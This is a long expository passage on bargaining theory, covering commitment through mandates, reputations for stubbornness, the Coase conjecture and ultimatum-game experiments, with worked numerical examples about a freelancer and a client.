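Miettinen and Perea suggest that short commitments describe negotiators whose principals set limits for each meeting and issue new instructions if the meeting fails. One of Schelling's two reasons for sending someone else to bargain is that the negotiator's instructions may be hard to change. An American official negotiating a tariff under a law that Congress will not have time to amend can refuse a concession more convincingly than one who is free to make it.

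The second reason is that the negotiator may have different incentives. A private driver's threat to sue over an accident is not very convincing, because a lawsuit is rarely worth the trouble to him. An insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. Union leaders sometimes create the incentive themselves. If they expect an offer of $1.60 and want $2, they may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would accept less than $2. They would then lose their jobs by compromising. But incentives can also weaken a negotiator, since someone whose pay depends more on reaching a deal than on its terms will be eager to settle.

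A mandate helps the principal only if the other side can see it. Suppose the client's directors allow their manager to pay up to 220. If the freelancer sees these instructions and knows that nobody can change them in time, she accepts 220, because a gain of 20 is better than nothing. If she only has the manager's word for it, she learns nothing, since a manager with authority to pay 300 would say the same. She may then hold out for 250, which he has no power to accept, and the deal may fail.

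She must also believe that the mandate will not change. If the directors are easy to reach, she can refuse 220 and wait for them to weigh a gain of 50 against no gain, so she is in effect bargaining with them. The same doubt would apply to an AI system that displayed its instructions if its owner could replace them at any time.

How long it takes to change the mandate also matters. In the earlier model of reply times, a client who needed four hours to consult his office got only 20 against an equally patient freelancer who answered within an hour. If we extend Miettinen and Perea's reasoning to unequal reply times, he gets 80 instead. In Rubinstein's model, he considers how much he would lose by refusing her offer. Here he has already ruled out anything below his limit, so she has to consider how much she would lose while his office prepared new instructions. Needing permission helps him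 if he can show, before the offer comes, that he has no authority to accept less. Otherwise it only slows his replies, which weakens his position.

Sending negotiators who have to report back can also delay agreement. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, studies bargaining over two rounds, where both sides name their demands at once and cannot react until the next round. Suppose the client and the freelancer are expected to split 100 evenly in the first round, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If the client refuses his 50, the freelancer may conclude that he expects more than 55.6 in the second round, because anything less would be worth under 50 today. She would then do best to give in, which gives him a reason to refuse the even split.

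Dekel shows that this reasoning rules out every immediate agreement when the two discount factors add to more than 1. Patience then causes delay, because a patient person is willing to refuse an offer just to look tough. The result depends on people reading refusals as a sign of toughness, and Dekel gives a three-round example in which an immediate agreement is not ruled out.

### Undoing a commitment in secret

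The main objection to commitment as a source of bargaining power is that both sides may want to undo the commitment. Suppose the freelancer has promised to refund her existing customers if she ever works for less than 280, and the client refuses to pay more than 250. They could sign a contract for 280, and she could return 30 to him without her customers knowing. Both would be better off than with no deal. If he expects her to agree to this, he has no reason to pay 280.

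Schelling saw the same problem in the bet on the house. The seller can offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. That person should accept, because he wins the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do while the bet stands. Once the bet is cancelled, the buyer is no longer committed. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would be too expensive, or with a firm that has a reputation for never renegotiating.

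A party can also escape a commitment by changing other terms of the deal. A client who has sworn not to pay more than 250 for the job can pay 250 and add 20 for fast delivery. Schelling notes that this weakens the commitment from the start, because the other side can see it too. He thinks people can commit more firmly to a principle, such as profit sharing, than to a number. It is hard to convince anyone that you will accept $2.07½ an hour but never $2.02¼, unless some rule produces the higher figure.

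One reply to the objection is that being able to back down reduces the value of a commitment but doesn't eliminate it. In Muthoo's formula, any cost of retreating increases a bargainer's share. If the freelancer loses an additional unit for each unit she concedes, and the client has no such loss, she gets 66.7. If she finds a way around her promise and loses only 0.2 for each unit, she still gets 54.5.

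This reply works only if backing down costs her something. If she can undo the promise secretly and for free, k₁ is zero and she is back at 50. The client also needs to know her cost, and she can hardly prove that she has no private way out. So the objection holds against a refund that she and the client can hide, and against a bet she can cancel by paying the other party a small fee.

A commitment is harder to undo by agreement when the penalty for retreating comes from many people who will see the result. A president who gives up a publicly announced demand may lose an election, and no single person can agree to waive that penalty. Similarly, a firm that sells at a published price would have to offer every customer the discount it gave to one. Both the demand and the final terms have to be public for this to work. Schelling notes that a bargainer whose opponent has an audience may try to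 keep the talks private. Ordinary contracts are usually confidential, so a freelancer negotiating one has little to bind herself with except a reputation for stubbornness.

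## Reputation for stubbornness as a form of commitment

A bargainer can profit from a reputation for stubbornness without being stubborn. Suppose one freelancer in a hundred would never work for less than 260, out of pride or because she follows a rule. Bargaining theorists call her a *committed type*, someone who always makes the same demand and never accepts less. The other ninety-nine are flexible and would take any price better than their alternative. But if they also ask for 260 and refuse anything less, the client cannot tell them from the committed type.

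The pretence works because the client learns from each refusal. Suppose he expects half of the remaining flexible freelancers to give in each week. A freelancer who is still asking for 260 after one week has about a 2% chance of being committed. After seven weeks the chance is 56%, and the client may well decide to pay.

### When only one side might be committed

Roger Myerson analysed this situation in a 1991 game theory textbook by adding to the game of alternating offers a small chance that one player is committed to a fixed share. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, restate his result: if offers are frequent, that player gets about the committed share or more, whichever side is more patient. If the freelancer discounts at 20% a week and the client at 5%, she gets about 20 of the 100 in Rubinstein's model. If there is also a 1% chance that she is committed to 60,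 she gets about 60.

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the client cannot hold out forever. He could take 40 today, so he waits only if he thinks she will probably soften soon. If she doesn't, he becomes more confident that she is committed, and by some date T he is convinced and pays.

The second step shows that T comes almost at once. Suppose it were a month away. A flexible freelancer knows that she can get 60 by holding out until T, so when T is near she won't settle for much less. A day before T, the client can therefore hope for only slightly more than 40, and waiting is worthwhile only if she is very likely to soften within hours. The same is true half a day before T, a quarter of a day before T, and so on. If he needs at least an even chance each time, the probability that she holds out through seven of these periods is at most 1 in 128. But that probability must be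 at least 1 in 100, because she is committed with a probability of 1 in 100 and a committed freelancer always holds out. The client therefore cannot be willing to wait so long.

### When both sides might be committed

Clients can be stubborn too. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) let each side be committed with a probability that both sides know. Suppose the freelancer asks for 260 and the client insists on 240, so each demands 60 of the 100.

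If she now suggested 250, he would know that she is flexible, but she still would not know whether he is. By Myerson's result, he could then get his 60. As Levin (2006) puts it in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, showing flexibility "basically means admitting defeat". Each side can therefore sensibly only insist on its own price or accept the other's. This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes that the other will quit first.

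Suppose the freelancer discounts at 5% a week and the client at 10%, and each has a 1% chance of being committed. Whoever gives in gets 40 and the other gets 60.

If the client were sure that she was about to give in, he would wait, and if he were sure that she never would, he would pay at once. In equilibrium, she gives in at a rate that makes him indifferent between the two. A week's wait costs him 10% of the 40 he could have now, which is 4. If she gives in, he gains 20. She must therefore give in at a rate of 0.2 a week, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting costs her only 2 a week, so he gives in at a rate of 0.1. In general, if she demands the fraction α₁ and he demands α₂, her concession rate is

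λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

and his is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

The rate at which she gives in depends on his impatience, so the more patient side gives in faster. This helps her, because when flexible freelancers give in quickly, one who is still holding out is more likely to be committed. Her reputation, meaning the probability that she is committed, grows exponentially from 1% at a rate of 0.2 a week and reaches 100% after about 23 weeks. His grows at 0.1 a week and would need 46 weeks.

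But both reputations must reach 100% at the same moment. Suppose the client became certain in week 23 that she was committed, while she still thought he might be flexible. A flexible client would then give in immediately. She would foresee this and stop giving in shortly before week 23, so he would no longer be willing to wait.

The slower side therefore needs a head start, which it can get only by giving in with some probability at the very beginning. If the client accepts 260 at once with probability 0.9, the probability that a client who does not accept is committed rises from 1% to 10%. From 10%, his reputation also reaches 100% in 23 weeks. Only one side can do this, because if both might give in at the first moment, each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other did.

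| Weeks without a deal | Probability that she is committed | Probability that he is committed | Chance that talks last this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 16.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 27.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 54.6% | 73.9% | 0.02% |
| 23 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

A flexible freelancer gets 60 with probability 0.9. Otherwise she enters a contest in which she expects 40 whether she holds out or gives in, so her overall expected payoff is 58. A flexible client expects 40, and the remaining 2 of the 100 is lost to delay. In one case in 10,000, both sides are committed and never agree.

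The loss is much larger when the two sides are evenly matched. If both discount at 5% a week, neither concedes at the outset, and each expects only 40. Half of such talks last longer than three and a half weeks, even though each side knows the other's reservation value and discount rate. The same happens at the original rates if the initial probability that the client is committed is 10%, which offsets his impatience.

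### Why a smaller demand can win more

Suppose the freelancer asks for 80 while the client still asks for 60. The client now loses little by waiting, because he would get only 20 by accepting her demand. She therefore gives in at a rate of only 0.05 a week, so her persistence is weaker evidence that she is committed. His rate is also 0.05, so he has no reason to give in at the start. She expects 40 instead of the 58 she would expect by asking for 60.

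In the full model, each side has several committed types, and a flexible bargainer chooses which to imitate. Abreu and Gul consider the limit as committed types become very rare on both sides at a similar pace. If some type exists for nearly every possible demand, the shares approach 66.7 for the freelancer and 33.3 for the client. Patience alone produced the same shares in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers.

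To see why, suppose she asks for 66 and the client asks for 36. She gives in at a rate of 1.7 a week and he gives in at 1.6, so her reputation grows slightly faster. That small difference decides the outcome when both reputations start near zero. When both ask for 60, the client gives in at once with probability 0.9 if each side has a 1 in 100 chance of being committed, and with probability 0.99 if that chance is 1 in 10,000. If she asked for more than 66.7, he could find a demand that made his reputation grow faster than hers.

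When the two sides are almost equally patient, committed types may have to be extremely rare for this result to be a good approximation. Suppose both sides ask for 60 and discount at 5% and 5.5%. Even if each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being committed, the less patient side gives in immediately just 72% of the time.

### Who makes the offers

Abreu and Gul's other main result is that the bargaining procedure hardly matters if both sides can make offers often. In Rubinstein's model, the freelancer gets more if she replies faster than the client. She loses that advantage when both sides may be committed, because the outcome then depends on how long each can hold out, not on who can make the next offer. The order in which the two sides first announce their demands can still matter, but this effect also disappears as committed types become rare.

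Rubinstein's theory explains a large difference in shares by the small loss from waiting for the next offer, while Abreu and Gul's explains it by a slight doubt about whether the other side is flexible. Abreu and Gul defend their choice by pointing out that a doubt can grow during the talks. In the worked case, the probability that the freelancer is committed rises from 1% to 55% in twenty weeks.

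### A share that a bargainer can guarantee

The 58 is an equilibrium prediction, so it assumes that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, assumes much less. The freelancer announces a demand for every future date, and the client believes that she will stick to it with probability at least ε. She knows only that he acts rationally on whatever else he believes. Wolitzky finds that the largest share she can guarantee herself is

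1/(1 − ln ε).

This is about 30% if ε is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7% if it is 1 in a million. At ε = 1 it is the whole surplus, as in a final offer. In the worked case, where ε is 1%, she can guarantee 17.8, less than a third of her equilibrium share. She gets the rest of that share only if the client has the right expectations.

To secure the 17.8, she has to ask for that amount plus compensation for delay. If both sides discount at 5% a week, her demand rises to 29.4 after ten weeks and to the whole surplus after about 34. The guarantee works because a client who refuses a modest demand must expect her to lower it soon. When she doesn't, he quickly concludes that she is committed. Wolitzky compares the added compensation to the strike pay that unions ask for as part of a settlement.

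### When the other side can leave

In the models discussed so far, a bargainer facing someone who seems committed has had to give in or wait. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that the option to leave can remove the gain from stubbornness altogether if leaving is better than accepting the stubborn side's demand.

Suppose the freelancer and the client are equally patient, a committed type on either side demands 60, and each side has an outside option worth 45. Neither would accept the 40 that a committed opponent leaves. If the client convinces the freelancer that he is committed, she takes her 45 elsewhere and he loses the deal. Both therefore do better to show that they are flexible, and they agree at once on an even split. Without the outside options, each would expect only 40.

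In the ordinary alternating-offers game, outside options worth 45 have no effect. They matter here because a player would take hers rather than accept 40 from a committed opponent. Compte and Jehiel find a similar result when only one side has such an option. If a player's option were worth only 35, she would accept the 40 rather than leave, and her opponent would again gain by pretending to be stubborn.

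Fanning and Wolitzky think this is mainly a problem for models with a few greedy committed types. If a flexible client can imitate a type that asks for 50 or 51, an outside option worth 45 gives the freelancer no reason to walk away.

### One firm and many freelancers

When two people bargain once, each can try to look stubborn. A firm that hires hundreds of freelancers once each is in a stronger position, because only the firm has future deals to protect. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the general result for such situations in 1989. As Abreu and Pearce (2007) summarise it in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, a sufficiently patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents gets nearly what it would get by fully committing to its best strategy, or more. This holds as long as the opponents think there is some chance that the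 player is committed to that strategy.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to never paying more than 210. Each freelancer can see how earlier talks ended, and she asks for either 210, which the firm always accepts, or 250. Asking for 210 gains her 10 for certain, while asking for 250 gains her 50 if the firm accepts and nothing if it refuses, so she asks for 250 only if she thinks the firm is at least 20% likely to accept. If the firm then refuses, the probability that it is committed rises by a factor of at least 1.25. After twenty refusals that probability is above 80%, and from then on everyone asks for 210.

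A flexible firm can therefore gain 90 on almost every job by giving up at most twenty deals. This limit does not grow with the number of jobs, so the lost deals matter little to a patient firm with enough jobs. A single AI model that bargained with many people would be in a similar position if they could find out how it had treated others.

The result weakens when the other side also expects to keep bargaining in the future. Abreu and Pearce note that the guaranteed payoff is then much lower, even for a player who is far more patient than the opponent. One reason is that a freelancer who expects to deal with the firm again may fear that it is the kind of firm that would treat her worse if she gave in.

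### Experiments with stubborn computers

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment based on Abreu and Gul's model. Both sides first named a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each side could only stick to its own or accept the other's. Some opponents were computers that never gave in, and participants did not know which. People demanded the same share as the computers more often than in a control group with only human opponents, apparently because they saw the advantage of being mistaken for a computer. But many asked for half, and others made aggressive demands too often. Disputes also lasted longer than the theory predicted.

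Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction on 392 people in Norway and Denmark. Participants made alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10% after each refusal. In the main comparison, they had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70%. Flexible players with no outside options would split the sum about 53 to 47 if they knew there were no committed types.

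Without an outside option, 45% of people's opening demands were for exactly 70% of the sum. When either side could leave with a third of the sum, only 13% were. The theory predicts a decrease, because leaving with a third is better than accepting the 30% that the computer offered.

The outside options made bargaining quicker but no more efficient, because people used them too often. In matches between two people, the responder left immediately in 18% of cases. The researchers attribute much of this to a dislike of unequal offers. A threat to leave can therefore discourage greedy demands but still waste part of the surplus when some people make those demands anyway.

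### Which committed types to assume

The most serious objection to these results is that they depend on which committed types the theorist puts into the model. In the worked case, every committed bargainer demands 60. If the two sides are equally patient, the model predicts that a fifth of the surplus is wasted, no matter how rare committed bargainers are. Adding types with more moderate demands removes most of that loss.

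Abreu and Gul give an example of a type that would upset their result about procedures. Suppose the stubborn freelancer asks for 60 but would accept 48, and she and the client are equally patient. A flexible client could offer 48. The stubborn freelancer would take it, while a flexible one would refuse, revealing that she is flexible, and bargain for about 50. Giving up a demand would no longer mean losing everything in dispute, and the details of the procedure could matter again.

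Abreu and Pearce allow far more complicated types, which may change their demands over time or react to what the other side does. As committed types become rare, the shares still approach those in Nash's theory of bargaining with threats. But they assume that every committed type truthfully announces its strategy at the start. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, extends their analysis to other kinds of types and finds that the prediction can fail. Suppose that for every freelancer who will never go below 260, ten claim the same but will accept any offer after eight weeks. A client who knows this has good reason to wait eight weeks. The example is realistic, since negotiators often abandon offers they have called final.

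One reply is to let the bargainers choose the demands they might become committed to. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 1999 model by Kambe in which both sides start out flexible, but each may become attached to whatever it has asked for. If both sides are equally likely to become attached, they ask for 66.7 and 33.3 in the worked case and agree at once. Other theorists ask which stubborn types would survive in a population. In a model by Abreu and Sethi, being flexible is a small disadvantage, so stubborn types never die out. Wherever some people insist on 60, others must ask for only 40. Embrey and colleagues found participants like the latter, who asked only for what the computers would leave them.

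These replies do not address another prediction of Abreu and Gul's model, that a bargainer who lowers a demand even slightly gives in completely almost at once. Real negotiators often lower their demands in small steps, and Fanning and Wolitzky report that people in early experiments did the same without settling immediately.

Heggedal and colleagues also ran their experiment without computer players. Between 10% and 13% of people seemed to be stubborn by nature, demanding more than two thirds even when the other side would do better to leave. Flexible players could have imitated them, but hardly any did. About 11% of people asked for more than two thirds when nobody could leave, and 10% did when both sides could. The researchers suggest that imitation needs a shared idea of what a stubborn bargainer would demand. The computer players provided one, since everyone knew how many there were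 and that they demanded 70%. The theory should therefore predict better for a store known for refusing to haggle than for two strangers negotiating a fee.

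## Sellers who cannot hold their price, and why patience can then hurt

A store known for never haggling can let a customer leave rather than give a discount it could easily afford. A seller without that reputation finds it harder to hold her price. When a buyer refuses her offer, she has reason to think he values the good less than she had hoped, and so to ask for less. Buyers who foresee the lower price wait for it.

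Suppose the freelancer would still work for as little as 200. The client knows what the job is worth to him, but she knows only that any value from 200 to 300 is equally likely. She makes all the offers, and he can only accept or refuse. If she could name one price and never change it, she would ask for 250. There is a one-in-two chance that he would accept, so she would gain 25 on average, compared with 24 at a price of 240 or 260.

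Now suppose she can name a new price after each refusal. If she took a refusal of 250 to mean that the client's value was below 250, her best next price would be 225. But a client who expects 225 in the next round won't pay 250 now. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a client who values the job at 300 gains 50 by accepting and 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 by waiting, so nobody accepts 250 and she learns nothing from a refusal.

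### The opening price

In 1983, Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi found prices that hold up under this reasoning. Wolitzky (2024) presents their solution in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*. If we count prices from 200 upwards in units of 100, the freelancer's cost is 0 and the client's value lies between 0 and 1.

Clients who value the job more lose more by waiting, so they buy first. Suppose a client accepts a price p if his value is at least λp, where λ > 1. After a refusal, the freelancer knows that his value is between 0 and λp. She faces the same problem on a smaller scale, so she multiplies her price by λp.

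Let K be her expected gain at the start. She sells at once with probability 1 − λp. Otherwise she continues a round later with everything scaled down, so

K = p(1 − λp) + δK(λp)².

If p is her best price, the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to p is zero:

1 − 2λp + 2δKλ²p = 0.

Multiplying this by p/2 and subtracting it from the equation for K leaves K = p/2, so her expected gain is half her opening price. A client whose value is exactly λp must also be indifferent between buying now and buying in the next round:

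λp − p = δ(λp − λp × p).

With s = √(1 − δ), these conditions give λ = 1/s and

p = s/(1 + s).

| Discount factor of both sides | Opening price, 0 to 1 | Price of the job | Her expected gain out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 250.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 224.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 209.1 | 4.5 |

When δ is 0, a later sale is worth nothing to either side, so the seller's first price is effectively final. When δ is 0.9, she asks for 224.0, then 218.3, then 213.9, and keeps lowering her price for as long as the client refuses.

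Shorter rounds mean a higher δ, so the table also shows the effect of letting her change her price more often. If both sides discount at 5% a week, she opens at about 218 if she can change her price weekly, 208 if daily and 202 if hourly. Being able to change her price quickly hurts her here, whereas quick replies were an advantage in the alternating-offers game.

### Whose patience hurts

Each row of the table makes both sides more patient together. If the freelancer has a discount factor δ₁ and the client δ₂, the same steps give an opening price of

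(1 − δ₂)/(1 + s − δ₂), where s is now √(1 − δ₁).

When the seller and the client both have a discount factor of 0.9, the price is 224. If only the client's factor rises to 0.99, the price falls to 203. If only the seller's rises to 0.99, the price rises to 250. The seller's patience still helps her because clients know that a patient seller is in less of a hurry to cut her price.

Patience does not protect a seller who can change her price very often. Suppose she discounts at 0.05% a week and the buyer at 5%, so she is a hundred times more patient. She opens at about 246 if she can change her price daily, 215 if hourly and 202 if every minute. She would do better if she could name a price only once a month.

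### Coase's conjecture

The economist Ronald Coase raised the problem in 1972. According to Wolitzky, Coase's example was the United States government selling federal land. Although the government is the only seller of that land, it would struggle to charge a monopoly price because it would be competing with its own future sales. Once the buyers who valued the land most had bought, the government would be tempted to sell the rest for less, so those buyers would wait. Selling to many buyers with different values is mathematically the same as selling to one client whose value is unknown, because the fraction of buyers who accept a price takes the place of the probability that the client accepts it.

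The *Coase conjecture* is that as the time between offers shrinks, the price falls to what the seller would charge if she knew the buyer had the lowest possible value, and the sale happens almost at once. For the freelancer, that price is 200. Few clients accept the first price, but the sale is still quick. At 5% a week, half of all clients accept within nine days if she changes her price daily, and within 41 hours if she changes it hourly.

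Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-Horizon Models of Bargaining with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied the case where both sides know that even the least keen buyer values the good at more than it costs the seller. Suppose the job is equally likely to be worth 220 or 300 to the client. A seller who could hold her price would ask for just under 300 and gain almost 50 on average.

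If the seller can't hold her price, she does best to ask for 220 and end the talks once no more than one in five of the remaining clients values the job at 300. The earlier prices follow by working backwards from that last round. With δ = 0.9, a client who values the job at 300 will pay at most 228 one round earlier, because waiting to pay 220 is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to him. In the round before that, he will pay at most 235.2. She asks for 235.2, then 228, then 220, and expects to gain 24.5.

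At 0.99, her prices are 222.4, 221.6, 220.8 and 220, and she expects only 20.5. She never needs more than four rounds here, however short they are. If a round lasts a minute, a client who values the job at 300 can get it for 220 by waiting a few minutes. Half of the possible clients would have paid 300, but this hardly raises the price.

When the lowest value equals the seller's cost, as with values from 200 to 300, there is no last price to work back from. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved the conjecture for this case in 1986, but only for *stationary* equilibria, in which a client's response to a new lowest price does not depend on the earlier prices.

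Wolitzky sketches the reasoning by considering whether the seller would gain from skipping one of her planned prices. Let Δ be the length of a round and r the discount rate. If rounds are very short, each day has so many that in at least one she sells with only a tiny probability η. Suppose she skips that round's price and goes straight to the next one. Everything she expects to earn afterwards, π, now arrives one round sooner, which is worth about rΔπ to her. She loses only on the few clients who would have paid the skipped price and now pay the next one. That price is lower by at most about 100rΔ, since otherwise even the keenest client would have waited for it, so she loses at most about 100rΔη.

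In equilibrium, skipping the price can't raise the seller's profit, so π is at most 100η. Shortening the rounds makes η as small as we like, so within a day she has almost nothing left to earn. Her price must be close to 200 by then, so nobody will pay much more than that today.

### When patience is the secret

In Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, the two sides take turns to make offers, and one of them does not know how patient the other is. Binmore and colleagues work through a version with fixed costs of delay. Suppose each round costs the freelancer 1 and the client either 3, in which case he is "weak", or 0.5, in which case he is "strong". The surplus is 100 and she makes the first offer. If she knew his cost, she would get all 100 from a weak client and 0.5 from a strong one. If she doesn't know it, the result depends on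 how likely she thinks each is:

| Chance that the client is weak | What she gets from a weak client | What she gets from a strong client |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 100 at once | 97 a round later |
| 37.5% to 50% | 3 at once | 0 a round later |
| Below 37.5% | 0.5 at once | 0.5 at once |

A weak client can gain a lot if the seller mistakes him for a strong one. If she thinks weak clients are rare, he keeps 99.5 instead of nothing. A strong client can lose about as much if she thinks he is probably weak. She then asks for everything, and he can prove that he is strong only by refusing and then offering her 97, which leaves him 2.5 after his cost of waiting.

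They agree within two rounds in every case, which is almost immediately if rounds are short. But both kinds of client get the strong client's terms only in the bottom row. In Coase's problem, by contrast, the price falls to the lowest value any buyer could have, no matter how few buyers have that value.

The table assumes that if the client unexpectedly refuses an offer and makes a counter-offer that only a strong client would find worthwhile, the freelancer concludes that he is strong. Without this assumption, there are equilibria in which the two sides hold out for many rounds because each expects to do worse by moving first.

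In 1988, Gul and Sonnenschein reached a result closer to Coase's for a game in which a seller and a buyer with a private value take turns making offers. Delay disappears as rounds get shorter, and the seller does as badly as if she were certain to face the strongest buyer. Binmore and colleagues are not convinced, because the proof relies on stationarity, an assumption they also reject for Rubinstein's original game.

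*One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) avoids that assumption by adding a small chance that either side is a committed type. Suppose again that the freelancer's rate is 5% and the client's is either 5% or 20%. With very few committed types, the freelancer gets only about 50, even if the client is much more likely to be the impatient kind, from whom she could otherwise get 80.

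This changes if the client can put off naming his first demand without revealing that he is flexible. Patient clients then stay silent to set themselves apart, and agreement can take a long time. In many cases the freelancer gets substantially more than 50, and the amount varies smoothly with the probability of each kind of client. A small change in the rules therefore decides whether a slight chance of meeting a patient opponent is enough to determine the price. I trust the version with delay more because real bargainers can usually choose when to speak.

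### Why private information matters more than who makes the offers

If the freelancer knew that the job was worth 300 to the client and she made all the offers, she would get 300, however patient he was. He would gain nothing by refusing, since she would ask for 300 again. Making frequent offers wouldn't hurt her, because she would learn nothing from a refusal. Frequent offers hurt her only when she has to learn his value from his refusals and can't commit to ignoring what she learns.

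The same problem can arise for a buyer. Suppose the client makes all the offers and doesn't know whether the freelancer's lowest price is 200 or 260. He would like to offer 200 and stick to it, but after a refusal he has good reason to offer more. If he can raise his offer often enough, he pays nearly 260 to either kind of freelancer. A firm that can update its bid every minute has this problem if it doesn't know the lowest prices people will accept.

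It makes less difference whether the side with the secret can also make offers. Wolitzky reports that Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere formalised this in 1992. A client who already gets the best possible terms when only the seller makes offers can do as well when he makes them too, as long as he can make an offer that he knows she will refuse and infer nothing from. Wolitzky calls this the "right to remain silent".

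The outcome is different when the secret is about quality. Suppose the freelancer is selling finished software, and only she knows whether it is good. Good software is worth 90 to her and 110 to the client, while bad software is worth 10 to her and 30 to him. Both are equally likely. Under the Coase conjecture, he would quickly offer 90, the least she would accept for good software. But the software is worth only 70 to him on average, so he would expect to lose 20. Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang showed in 2006 that in such cases agreement takes a substantial time even when offers are very frequent. If good software were worth 150 to him and bad software 70, the average would be 110, so he could offer 90 without expecting a loss and the conjecture would hold.

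### How a seller can keep her price up

Any device that binds the freelancer to 250 would solve her problem, and in some cases her clients' expectations would too. Suppose everyone expects her to lower her price very slowly, and expects that if she cuts it faster, she will then keep cutting it as Coase predicted. She would lose nearly all her future gains by making a fast cut, so she keeps to the slow schedule. Ausubel and Deneckere proved in 1989 that, when the lowest value equals the seller's cost and both sides are patient enough, expectations like these can support almost any average gain between 0 and 25. When the lowest value is clearly above her cost, reasoning back from a final price usually leaves only one equilibrium, so her clients' expectations can't help her in this way.

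A slight reputation for stubbornness helps the seller less than it does when both sides know the surplus. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Roman Inderst, who assumed the seller might be committed to her price. Coase's prediction still held unless the chance of commitment was substantial.

Economists have shown that renting out a product instead of selling it, or having limited production capacity, can keep the price above Coase's prediction. A firm that rents out a machine has less reason than a seller to cut its price next month, because the lower rent would also apply to its existing customers. Limited capacity slows a firm's sales, so buyers who wait risk being served late.

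Surprisingly, a freelancer can hold the price if the client has an alternative. Simon Board and Marek Pycia showed in 2014 that if buyers can leave for an outside option of any positive value, the seller charges the monopoly price and never lowers it. Suppose every client would gain 10 by having the job done in-house, however much he values the job. The freelancer asks for 245. Clients who value the job at more than 255 accept, and the others leave at once.

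To see why nobody waits, suppose some clients did, and consider the one who values the job least. The freelancer will never lower her price by more than it takes to make him accept, so he can't expect to gain more than 10 in any later round. He would do better to leave and take his 10 now. Since everyone who refuses 245 leaves, she has no reason to cut the price later, and clients who value the job more gain nothing by waiting.

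With a discount factor of 0.99, the freelancer gains 20.3 on average instead of 4.5. The client's average gain falls from 43.2 to 20.1, even though he now has an alternative. In Rubinstein's game with known values, an alternative worth 10 would have had no effect. The result requires every client to have an alternative. Clients without one would have no reason to leave after refusing 245, and the freelancer would again be tempted to lower her price for them.

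## How people divide the surplus in experiments and markets

Except for the committed types, bargainers in these models accept any price that leaves them better off than refusing. Real people often reject such prices, even when refusing cannot get them anything better later.

### Final offers that people refuse

The simplest test is the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. The proposal is like the freelancer's final offer, with an experimenter to enforce it, so in theory the proposer gets 99 of the 100.

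Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze reported the first ultimatum game experiment in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982). The most common offer was half the sum. The average was 37%, and it fell only to 32% when the same people played again a week later. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004). On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders refused 16% of the offers. With larger sums, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often.

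Proposers may offer 40 out of 100 because they are generous or because they fear refusal, and fear alone could explain the offer. Suppose clients refuse an offer of 10 half the time but an offer of 40 only one time in twenty. A selfish freelancer expects to earn 45 if she offers 10 and 57 if she offers 40, so she offers 40.

Being able to make a final offer is worth much less than the theory predicts. A proposer who asks for 60% of the surplus and is refused 16% of the time averages about 50%. She could get the same by offering an even split, which hardly anyone refuses.

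### Counter-offers that cost money

In the ultimatum game, the responder can do nothing after he refuses. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, let him make a counter-offer. They gave each side a discount factor of either 0.4 or 0.6 and let the talks run for two or three rounds, which makes eight versions of the game. Backward induction gives the first proposer these shares of 100:

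| Discount factors (first proposer, other side) | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 60 | 76 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 60 | 84 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 40 | 76 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 40 | 64 |

The figure of 84 is the freelancer's share in the three-round example that introduced Rubinstein's model. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses the same version to study people who bargain with software.

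The first proposer's predicted share ranges from 40 to 84, but actual offers stayed close to an even split. First proposers usually kept a little more than half whatever the equilibrium prediction, even in the versions where it was only 40.

Responders refused about one first offer in six. In roughly four out of five of those cases, they then asked for a share that, after discounting, was worth less to them than the one they had refused. Suppose the client has a discount factor of 0.4, refuses 30 and asks for 60 in the next round. Getting 60 one round later is worth only 24 to him now. To do better than 30, he would have to ask for more than 75 and leave the freelancer less than 25.

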